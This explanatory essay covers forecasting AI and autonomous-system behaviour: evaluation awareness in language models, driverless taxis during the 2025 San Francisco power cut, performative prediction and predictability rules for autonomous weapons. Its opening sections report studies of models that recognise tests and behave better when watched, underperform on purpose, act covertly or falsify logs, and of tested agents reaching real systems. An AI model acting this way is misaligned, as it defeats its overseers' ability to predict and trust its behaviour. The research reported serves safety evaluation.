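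Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a question about it | 11.0% | 2.3% |
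| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

An observer who only counted spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

Asking a model directly gives something closer to an upper limit on how well it detects tests, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify records of 413 tests and 333 real uses. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. But the scores depended partly on the method. All the models tended to rate records written by Claude as more like real use, and questions that worked well for one model could do barely better than chance with another.

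Many tests are much easier to recognise than that. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records from several kinds of test, and it identified at least 98.9% of each kind as tests. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones where users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

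Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the symbol § when it classified a prompt as a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. When its instructions included a reminder that it was this kind of model, it printed the symbol for 99.7% of questions from a general knowledge exam, but for only 5% of harmful requests from a safety test. It printed the symbol for 15% of real conversations, so by this measure it classified ordinary use as a test more often than it did the safety test.

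The researchers then tried several methods of predicting when the symbol would appear from the model's internal activations, but none worked reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports somewhat more success with six open models. Activations at the best point in each model distinguished tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7, but this difference hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. An outside observer has even less information, because they can't see the activations.

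### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test spoils a forecast only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks that it thinks are real and 1% of those it thinks are tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its rates of misbehaviour will be:

in tests: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

in real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

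The test underestimates the real rate by a factor of more than three. If the model misbehaved on 10% of tasks whatever it believed, the test would be accurate even if the model recognised it every time.

To measure the difference, researchers have to change what the model believes without changing the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less likely to say that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. This suggests that recognising tests had been improving its behaviour, but altering activations can also damage a model. When Heidari and colleagues altered another model's activations, some settings made it return empty responses.

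A gentler method is to add or remove sentences about testing in the model's written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues report that this changed how often models acted covertly in research by Apollo and OpenAI, but had small effects at most on open models in a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study that looked for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model obeys depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five of 25 models had a gap of more than one percentage point.

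A model may also recognise a test and misbehave anyway. In the o3 training run, reasoning about grading and oversight became much more common, but misbehaviour stayed about as frequent or increased in many of the alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying harmful instructions.

Later training had opposite effects in two of these tests. In one that gave the model a reason to underperform, reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the second test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the second test became honest or learned not to write down its thoughts about the test.

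Recognising a test therefore seems to change some models' behaviour a lot and others' hardly at all, and an observer can't tell how much a model is affected from how often it recognises tests. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Tests that resemble real use

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model, which also reduced the clues that it was being tested. GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests. In replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

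The replays also predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common between releases. They were right 84% of the time when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, and it covers only banned content. For the kinds of misbehaviour that test covers, the replays were right 92% of the time and the test 54%, which is close to chance.

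Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may open files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased agent do this on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex. They gave this model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services.

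To check the result, the researchers gave a version of GPT-5.4 a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. A model better at this task might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

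Companies can also use simulations without expecting them to match reality. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on simulated customers, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. This catches problems such as failed tool calls before they reach customers, but the bank still relies on results from real customers to decide what to deploy.

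For some situations, observers have no real use to replay in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to these models. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are. The people running a test can also misjudge its conditions. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems.

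### When predictability costs the agent

Being predictable can disadvantage an agent even if it never notices its observers. Carscoops' *PSA*, an article from September 2026, describes a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the road in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi. He then ran alongside it and stepped out again, and made further attempts after that. The car stopped every time, and a driver stuck behind it had to change lanes.

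The problem was that the man's forecast was correct. Michieli and Badia (2018) had warned in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians and human drivers might dominate cars programmed to avoid accidents. Their evidence came from theory and simulations of pedestrians, so it gives little indication of how often real drivers would do this. If enough people did, a car could end up hardly moving, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

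Predictability is harmless, and usually helpful, when the observer and the agent want the same thing. If a pedestrian who only wants to cross safely knows that the car will stop, both the pedestrian and the car's owner benefit. Predictability harms the agent when the observer can gain at its expense and the agent predictably gives way. If buyers know that a sales agent will accept any price above $60, they will offer $61. But a sales agent that predictably refuses anything below $100 may get better offers because buyers expect it to refuse.

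A driverless car can't use this second strategy, because predictably refusing to stop would kill people. Some engineers have therefore proposed that it give way most of the time, but not always.

### Whether an agent should act at random

Randomness is clearly useful when the agent and its observer have opposed interests and choosing at random barely reduces the agent's performance. Suppose a security robot can guard only one of two gates each night. If it follows a fixed schedule, a thief who learns the schedule can always use the other gate. If it tosses a coin each night, the thief will meet it half the time, however long he has watched it. Planning a robot's movement to hide its goal from a hostile observer works for a similar reason.

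Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, applied this idea to a small self-driving vehicle. In their model, the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point, and on each turn both choose to go fast or slow. Each would prefer the other to slow down, but a collision is very bad for both. The best strategy for each is to choose at random, with a chance of slowing that rises as they get closer. Some chance of not slowing always remains, and this threat gives the other side a reason to give way.

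The size of the threat depends on how much the pedestrian wants to avoid a conflict. Suppose waiting costs her 5 seconds, and she considers a conflict as bad as losing C seconds. If the car refuses to give way with probability n, it is worth her while to step out when n × C is less than 5. To deter her, n must be at least 5/C:

| Cost of a conflict to the pedestrian | How often the car must refuse to give way |
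|---|---|
| 3 seconds | No threat is enough |
| 100 seconds | 5% |
| 5,000,000 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Soni and Fox tested their vehicle on 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. People gave way more often as they got closer to it, much as the model predicted. The model best fitted their behaviour when it treated a collision as equivalent to a 3-second delay, whereas the vehicle had assumed 100 seconds. People probably weren't afraid of the vehicle, since it moved at 0.2 metres per second and carried a passenger who could stop it. The passenger made three emergency stops for pedestrians who were exploiting this safeguard, all of whom said they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions.

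The experiment didn't compare the vehicle with one that always gave way, so it can't show whether randomness reduces exploitation. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but that figure doesn't show this either, because the researchers moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close.

For real cars, a random refusal to stop seems indefensible to me­as a general policy even at one in a million.

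If people absent-mindedly stepped in front of a company's cars ten million times a year, the cars would hit about ten of them. The threat also wouldn't deter anyone who hadn't heard of it. Nobody could learn of so small a risk by watching a car stop 1,000 times, by the 3/n rule, so the company would have to announce that its cars sometimes choose not to brake.

Soni and Fox suggest the milder threat of coming uncomfortably close without touching anyone. For example, a car could vary how early it slows down but always brake in time. This is more reasonable, but it removes the early slowing that helps honest pedestrians predict the car. It also wouldn't deter someone like the man in the video, who seems to have wanted to see the car react.

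### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is forecasting in which the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose a city publishes the chance that driverless taxis will get stuck outside the station in the evening. When the forecast is high, some passengers go elsewhere, and fewer taxis get stuck. If the city publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

0.6 − 0.5p

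A forecast of 60% makes the true figure 30%, and a forecast of 30% makes it 45%. To find a forecast that proves correct, we set p equal to the result:

p = 0.6 − 0.5p

1.5p = 0.6

p = 0.4

Only a forecast of 40% proves correct. Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that it is calibrated to the outcomes it causes instead of to past data.

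The city doesn't need to know the formula to find this value. It could publish one forecast for a month, observe how often taxis get stuck, and publish that figure the next month. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. The table shows the published forecasts for three possible reactions, ignoring chance variation:

| Month | True probability is 0.6 − 0.5p | True probability is 0.8 − p | True probability is 1 − 1.5p, but at least 0 |
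|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% | 85% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 20% | 0% |

A forecast of 40% would be correct in all three columns, but repeated forecasting reaches it only in the first. If the true probability is a + bp when the forecast is p, each update multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable value by b. The forecasts settle if b is between −1 and 1, which means that a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the true probability.

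*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves a more general version for predictors that their owners keep retraining on new data. Retraining settles on a stable predictor if outcomes change little enough when the predictor changes and if the measure of error is well behaved, as squared error is in the taxi example.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that suitably modified retraining can settle on a stable forecast even when the predictor strongly influences the outcome, as long as something else also affects it. The paper also shows how to work out the strength of the reaction from two consecutive updates. In the last column, lowering the forecast from 60% to 10% raised the true figure from 10% to 85%, or 1.5 points for each point of reduction. The city can use this rate to calculate the stable value of 40% directly.

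People may also take time to react. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies cases in which the outcome depends on the current state of the population as well as on the latest forecast. Suppose people react as strongly as in the last column, but the true figure moves only halfway to its new value each month. Starting from 60%, the next forecasts would be 35%, 41.3% and 39.7%, so the delay lets them settle.

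Publishing a stable forecast can still do harm. Suppose that publicity about people blocking taxis encourages others to try it, so that when the published forecast is p, the true probability that someone blocks a trip is 0.1 + 0.5p. The stable forecast is 20%, and it would be accurate. But without a forecast the probability would be 10%, so publishing the 20% forecast would double the number of blocked trips.

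Developers face a similar problem when they forecast how a new model will behave. If a forecast of frequent misbehaviour leads them to fix the model, the misbehaviour won't appear and the forecast will look wrong. They can avoid this by forecasting what would happen if they released the model unchanged. However, they can check such a forecast only if they release the model unchanged, which they are most likely to do when the forecast is reassuring. A good record on those releases would be weak evidence that their more alarming forecasts are accurate.

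## Driverless taxis in unusual conditions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo was running hundreds of driverless taxis in the city. Most of them kept moving for several hours, but in the evening many stopped in the road. An observer who relied on their record would have expected them to keep moving, because they had coped with smaller power cuts before.

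### The San Francisco power cut

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car is unsure, it can ask a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and then waits for an answer. The assistant doesn't steer the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants only answer questions, and the car can reject their advice.

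A few days after the power cut, Waymo published its first detailed account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. It reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in their requests for confirmation had created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer then added to the congestion.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, the electricity company's statement in Smart Cities Dive (2025), and city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

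| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals fail |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main power cut begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
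| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more, although the city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. KQED and the county's transport authority, SFCTA, seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars when they describe more than 1,500 stalled taxis.

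Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It did not publish the number of stops on a normal Saturday, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 1,593 were due to the power cut. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. City staff believe that 42 is an undercount because they had more urgent work than writing reports.

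Some of the incidents were serious. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, considered that explanation, but also that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice or that the assistants might have received more requests than they could handle. Waymo's account supports the last explanation. Smith could list it without inside information, but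 he couldn't tell that it was the right one until Waymo published its account.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and should reduce the number of requests they send. The company told city officials that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

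### Why one car's record did not forecast the fleet

The power cut made many cars ask for help at about the same time, from a service that all the cars shared. It had seemed reasonable to predict that each crossing would go as it had before, because for any single car the power cut looked like a mild shift that only made dark signals more common.

Suppose a car asks for confirmation at 2% of dark signals (an invented rate, because Waymo hasn't published the real one). On an ordinary day when the fleet crosses 50 dark signals, it would send one request, and someone would answer promptly. During the power cut, it would send 140 requests in 7,000 crossings.

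Spread over eleven hours, 140 requests would be easy to handle. The trouble starts when they arrive together. Suppose, again for illustration, that five assistants are free to answer them and each request takes two minutes. The assistants can then answer 75 requests in half an hour. If the requests arrive evenly over that time, the last car waits this long before someone turns to its request:

| Requests in half an hour | Wait for the last car |
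|---|---|
| 75 or fewer | None |
| 80 | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes |
| 140 | 26 minutes |

Each car behaves the same way in every row, making requests at the same rate and waiting in the same way, but the result is a brief pause in the first row and a blocked junction in the last. An observer who had only seen the cars cope with fewer than 75 requests would have had no warning of what happened at 100.

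The invented rate is probably too low for that evening. If only a fifth of the 1,593 long stops came from requests at dark signals, there were more than 300 such requests, not counting those answered within two minutes. Heavy traffic may have made the junctions more confusing, and stopped cars could cause further stops. Smith saw in pictures of the jams that some Waymo cars were blocking others, and suggested that staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

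In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This is probably plenty when the cars need help at different times. The hotline, also a shared service, failed too when many people needed it at once.

A problem that affects many taxis at once can be almost invisible in the record of any one of them. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 taxis, each is stuck 1% of the time. If they get stuck independently, about eight are stuck at any moment, and almost never more than 20. But if a power cut on one day in a thousand makes each taxi stuck 20% of the time that day, about 160 are stuck at once. Over the whole period, this raises the share of time each taxi is stuck from 1% to only 1.02%.

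Pooling the records of identical cars therefore gives a good estimate of how often one car gets stuck, but not of whether many cars will get stuck together. To predict that, an observer needs records of the whole fleet at the same moment, including on its worst days.

The cars in a driverless fleet have several things in common besides remote assistants. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). They had gone to the same event and met the same traffic. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. An alert for dark traffic lights would not have helped in either case.

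### Floods, smoke, school buses and emergency scenes

These cars have also handled other changes in conditions poorly. For each problem, the table separates what an outsider could have known beforehand from what only the company could have found out.

| Condition | What an outsider could have known | What only the company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Power cuts are common in California, and cars sometimes ask for remote help | How often cars ask at dark signals, and how many requests staff can answer at once |
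| Flooded street | Heavy rain is forecast, and some streets tend to flood | How the software distinguishes a puddle from deep water |
| Smoke | Fires produce smoke that can hide a road | Whether the software recognises smoke |
| Stopped school bus | Traffic must stop when the bus extends its stop sign | How reliably the car detects the sign, and what remote assistants tell it |
| Emergency scene | Crews may block roads or direct traffic by hand | Whether a car has received a warning to stay away, and how fast staff can move it |

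Companies sometimes learn that their driverless taxis can't handle a condition only after one has failed in it. In July 2026, Amazon's driverless-taxi company Zoox recalled more than 100 vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. A few months earlier, Waymo issued a recall because several of its taxis had driven into flooded streets. Another Waymo recall concerned closed roads and construction zones. Such recalls are usually carried out through a software update. Because the cars run the same software, one car's failure is good evidence of how all the others would behave in the same conditions.

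A recall makes it easier to predict what a car will avoid, but not necessarily what it will do instead. Several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when streets flooded in San Francisco in November 2026 (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). An observer who had read about the earlier recall could reasonably have expected the cars to avoid deep water. But a car could do that by taking another street or by stopping in the lane, which would affect the traffic behind it very differently.

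The same behaviour can have more than one cause. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, mentions a software recall in December 2025 because some Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven driverless-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a separate case. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. An observer who knew about the recall and believed this claim would have been too confident that the problem was solved.

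The most useful evidence about emergency scenes was an earlier failure of Waymo's hotline. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company. The December emergency was different but depended on the same hotline, so city staff had good reason to doubt that the hotline would work in the next emergency, even though they couldn't know how the cars would behave at unlit traffic lights.

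### Crash rates and rear-end collisions

The best independent evidence suggests that driverless taxis crash much less than human drivers in the conditions where Waymo has operated. These incidents don't show that driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, is a preprint submitted to a journal. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that only 22% were, or might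 have been, serious enough to report.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the main results. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If the researchers classified the crashes correctly, the usual 95% range for a count of 64 would put the reduction between about 60% and 76%. The difference varied between cities:

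| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that they often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. The study also excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo did, so the study had to rely on Waymo's own figures.

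Rear-end collisions provide some evidence of how well other drivers anticipate what these cars will do. A pedestrian in front of a taxi wants to know whether it will stop, but a driver behind it needs to know whether it might stop for no obvious reason. If Waymo's cars often surprised the drivers behind them, we might expect them to be rear-ended more often than other cars.

Other vehicles seem to hit Waymo's cars less often than they hit human-driven cars. Per mile, they rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, so the improvement was much smaller for crashes that depend mainly on someone else's reaction.

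Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human drivers over the same distance, but people can get the opposite impression by looking at the share of crashes instead of the rate. Suppose, using an invented figure, that human drivers are hit from behind in 20 of every 100 crashes. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes and be hit from behind in 12 of them. Those collisions would make up about 38% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 20% for human drivers.

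However, the lower rate doesn't prove that other drivers predict Waymo's cars well. The study couldn't match the time of day, and a taxi that mostly drives when traffic is light would have fewer cars behind it. Some drivers may also recognise a Waymo and leave more space because they don't trust it. ScienceBlog describes a separate analysis of Waymo's driving up to January 2025, in which most types of crash became less common but the results for rear-end collisions were less clear.

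The evidence about sudden stops is weaker. A TechCrunch investigation of workplace injury records, summarised by Engadget, found that dozens of test drivers at Waymo and Zoox were hurt in 2025. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. This shows that even trained people inside the cars can fail to anticipate a stop. But the report covers cars in testing and gives no rate per mile or figure for human drivers, so it doesn't show whether a driver behind an ordinary driverless taxi faces more sudden stops than one behind a human-driven taxi.

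### Why a low average says little about rare conditions

A crash rate is a good starting point for some forecasts, such as how many insurance claims a fleet will produce on ordinary streets next year. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argues, in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles instead of overreacting to a single viral video. He is right if the question is whether the cars crash less than human drivers do.

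Observers who want to predict whether a fleet will block other vehicles can learn little from its crash record. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes has not crashed, and all 1,593 stops during the power cut could have happened without adding a crash to the record.

Even for crashes, an average can hide a severe problem in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 10,000 takes place during a power cut, and the cars crash 100 times as often on those miles. Their average crash rate would rise by only about 1%. The whole study had 64 crashes, and chance could easily change that total by ten or more, so nobody could detect such a small increase.

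More miles don't help much if few of them include a large power cut. Fifty million miles may contain thousands of rainy evenings but at most one or two occasions when a third of a city loses power. By the 3/n rule, even 30 such occasions without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%.

A change in fleet size can also be a shift. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early on, when it had fewer cars, and said after the power cut that it was changing them to suit its current scale. If a company doubles its fleet without adding remote assistants, its record in smaller emergencies becomes a worse guide to how it will handle the next one, even though the cars and streets are the same.

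### What regulators required and proposed in 2026

Before the power cut, a 2024 California law had already given companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute call, but not how long a car waits after asking a remote assistant for help.

The California Public Utilities Commission asked companies and public agencies what else it should do. Waymo replied that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals and it had already made improvements.

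SFMTA, writing also for the city's police, fire and emergency departments, wanted much more. It asked the state to make companies:

- write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and update them as the fleets grow
- consult local agencies about these plans and test them together in exercises
- tell cities how many stops occur, where they happen and how long they last

The last request matters most to an outside observer. Waymo first claimed that its figures for the power cut were confidential, then voluntarily released the totals without locations or durations. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives also declined to say, at a city hearing in March, how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Cities therefore still can't tell whether the stops tend to happen near fire stations or on important bus routes.

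The commission also asked whether companies should publish every change to their operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. This domain is similar to what Zhou and colleagues call a validity envelope. Waymo opposed publishing every change, arguing that California's Department of Motor Vehicles already publishes a description of each company's domain. But the cars were designed to handle dark signals, so such a description would not have helped anyone forecast the events of 20 December, which depended on how many dark signals the cars could handle at once.

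Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting standards for remote drivers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe. Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all refused to answer. According to Capitol Releases, he planned a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and connection delays, and include reporting requirements.

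For forecasting, how the rate of requests for help changes with conditions matters more than whether the rate is high, which critics often treat as a sign that the cars aren't really autonomous. If Waymo had published its request rate at dark traffic signals, the number of assistants available and the usual time per request, an outsider could have estimated in advance the queue of requests in a city-wide power cut. A company may reasonably want to keep these numbers from its competitors, but it could give them to regulators.

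Electrek reports that Tesla cited the power cut in a regulatory filing to argue for keeping drivers in cars. Electrek calls this argument misleading because Tesla's system needs a human to drive. A person in the car can cross a dark junction without waiting for a remote assistant, but the success of cars with drivers on board gives no evidence about how Tesla's driverless Cybercabs would cope.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration warned in July 2026 that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Later that month, it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA argues that these standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. Under this proposal, companies would have to identify such situations, demonstrate what their cars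 do in them, and define what a remote assistant may authorise.

IIHS wants better national data on crashes and mileage, because its researchers can't keep reading every incident report by hand as fleets grow. Better data would make averages more reliable and allow comparisons between companies. It would do little to help observers predict the next fleet-wide failure unless companies also had to report long stops that don't lead to a crash.

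Emergency exercises could provide some of the missing evidence. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, thinks regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Two months before the power cut, Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his coauthor had proposed compulsory simulations of emergencies. A useful exercise would have to include the services that the cars share. For example, a company could simulate requests from 800 cars in the same hour, with half the remote assistants unavailable and dispatchers calling the hotline, and measure how long the last car waits. Testing one car at one dark signal, even repeatedly, would not reveal the delays that occur when many cars request help at once.

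## Predictability as a requirement for autonomous weapons

Many governments want a rule that commanders may use a weapon that chooses its own targets only if they can foresee its effects in the place where it will operate. This would be stricter than what San Francisco officials wanted after the power cut, which was for taxi companies to test their emergency plans before the next one.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under a 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons, contains a draft of this requirement. It defines such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so a drone whose pilot picks every target remotely doesn't count. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who uses an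 autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

The draft prohibits using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. A manufacturer's claim that the weapon is generally reliable wouldn't be enough, because the draft concerns particular people and circumstances. However, these people need to foresee the weapon's effects, which is often easier than foreseeing its exact actions. For example, a commander who knows what a weapon could hit doesn't need to know the path it will fly.

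### Consistent performance and foreseeable effects

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that people want military AI to do what they expect, and for reasons they can understand.

"Doing what they expect" can mean performing as consistently as in tests, or acting in a way that a commander can foresee in a particular place. A landmine is predictable only in the first sense. It explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but the soldier who buries it can't foresee who will step on it, or in which year. Similarly, a drone may recognise trucks with the same accuracy every day, but a commander can't infer from this which trucks will drive under it this afternoon.

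The landmine also shows that predictability differs from understandability, since nobody can predict its victims even though anyone can understand how it works. Conversely, a ship's crew might correctly predict from thousands of trials that a neural network will recognise incoming missiles, though no one understands how it does so.

Understanding how a system works is most useful when conditions change. Suppose engineers discover that a system recognises tanks mainly by their hot engines. A commander can then predict that it will miss tanks parked overnight, even if no test included such tanks.

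Holland Michel's study examines how predictable a weapon should be for a given use and how to assure that predictability. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of the study, noted that it was unclear how to measure or enforce the required level of predictability. Governments still disagreed about the wording six years later. A United Nations transcript from September 2026 records Australia's concern that terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings.

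During the same session, according to another United Nations transcript, the group's chair revised a clause to require that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, be predictable. This change was important because even a landmine's operation is predictable. He also removed the word "adequate" because some delegates found it ambiguous. However, no weapon's effects are perfectly predictable, so someone still has to decide how predictable they must be.

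### The argument for restrictions

The legal argument has three premises:

1. A lawful attack requires the people who plan or order it to judge its effects in advance.
2. If a weapon selects its own targets, they need a forecast of the weapon's behaviour to make that judgement.
3. Conditions in combat differ from those in tests, and opponents change them deliberately.

Its supporters conclude that states should ban some autonomous weapons and confine the use of others.

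Commanders must judge an attack's effects in advance because the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons. But the law requires a reasonable judgement, not certainty. An artillery officer, for example, knows roughly how far shells will scatter but not where each one will land.

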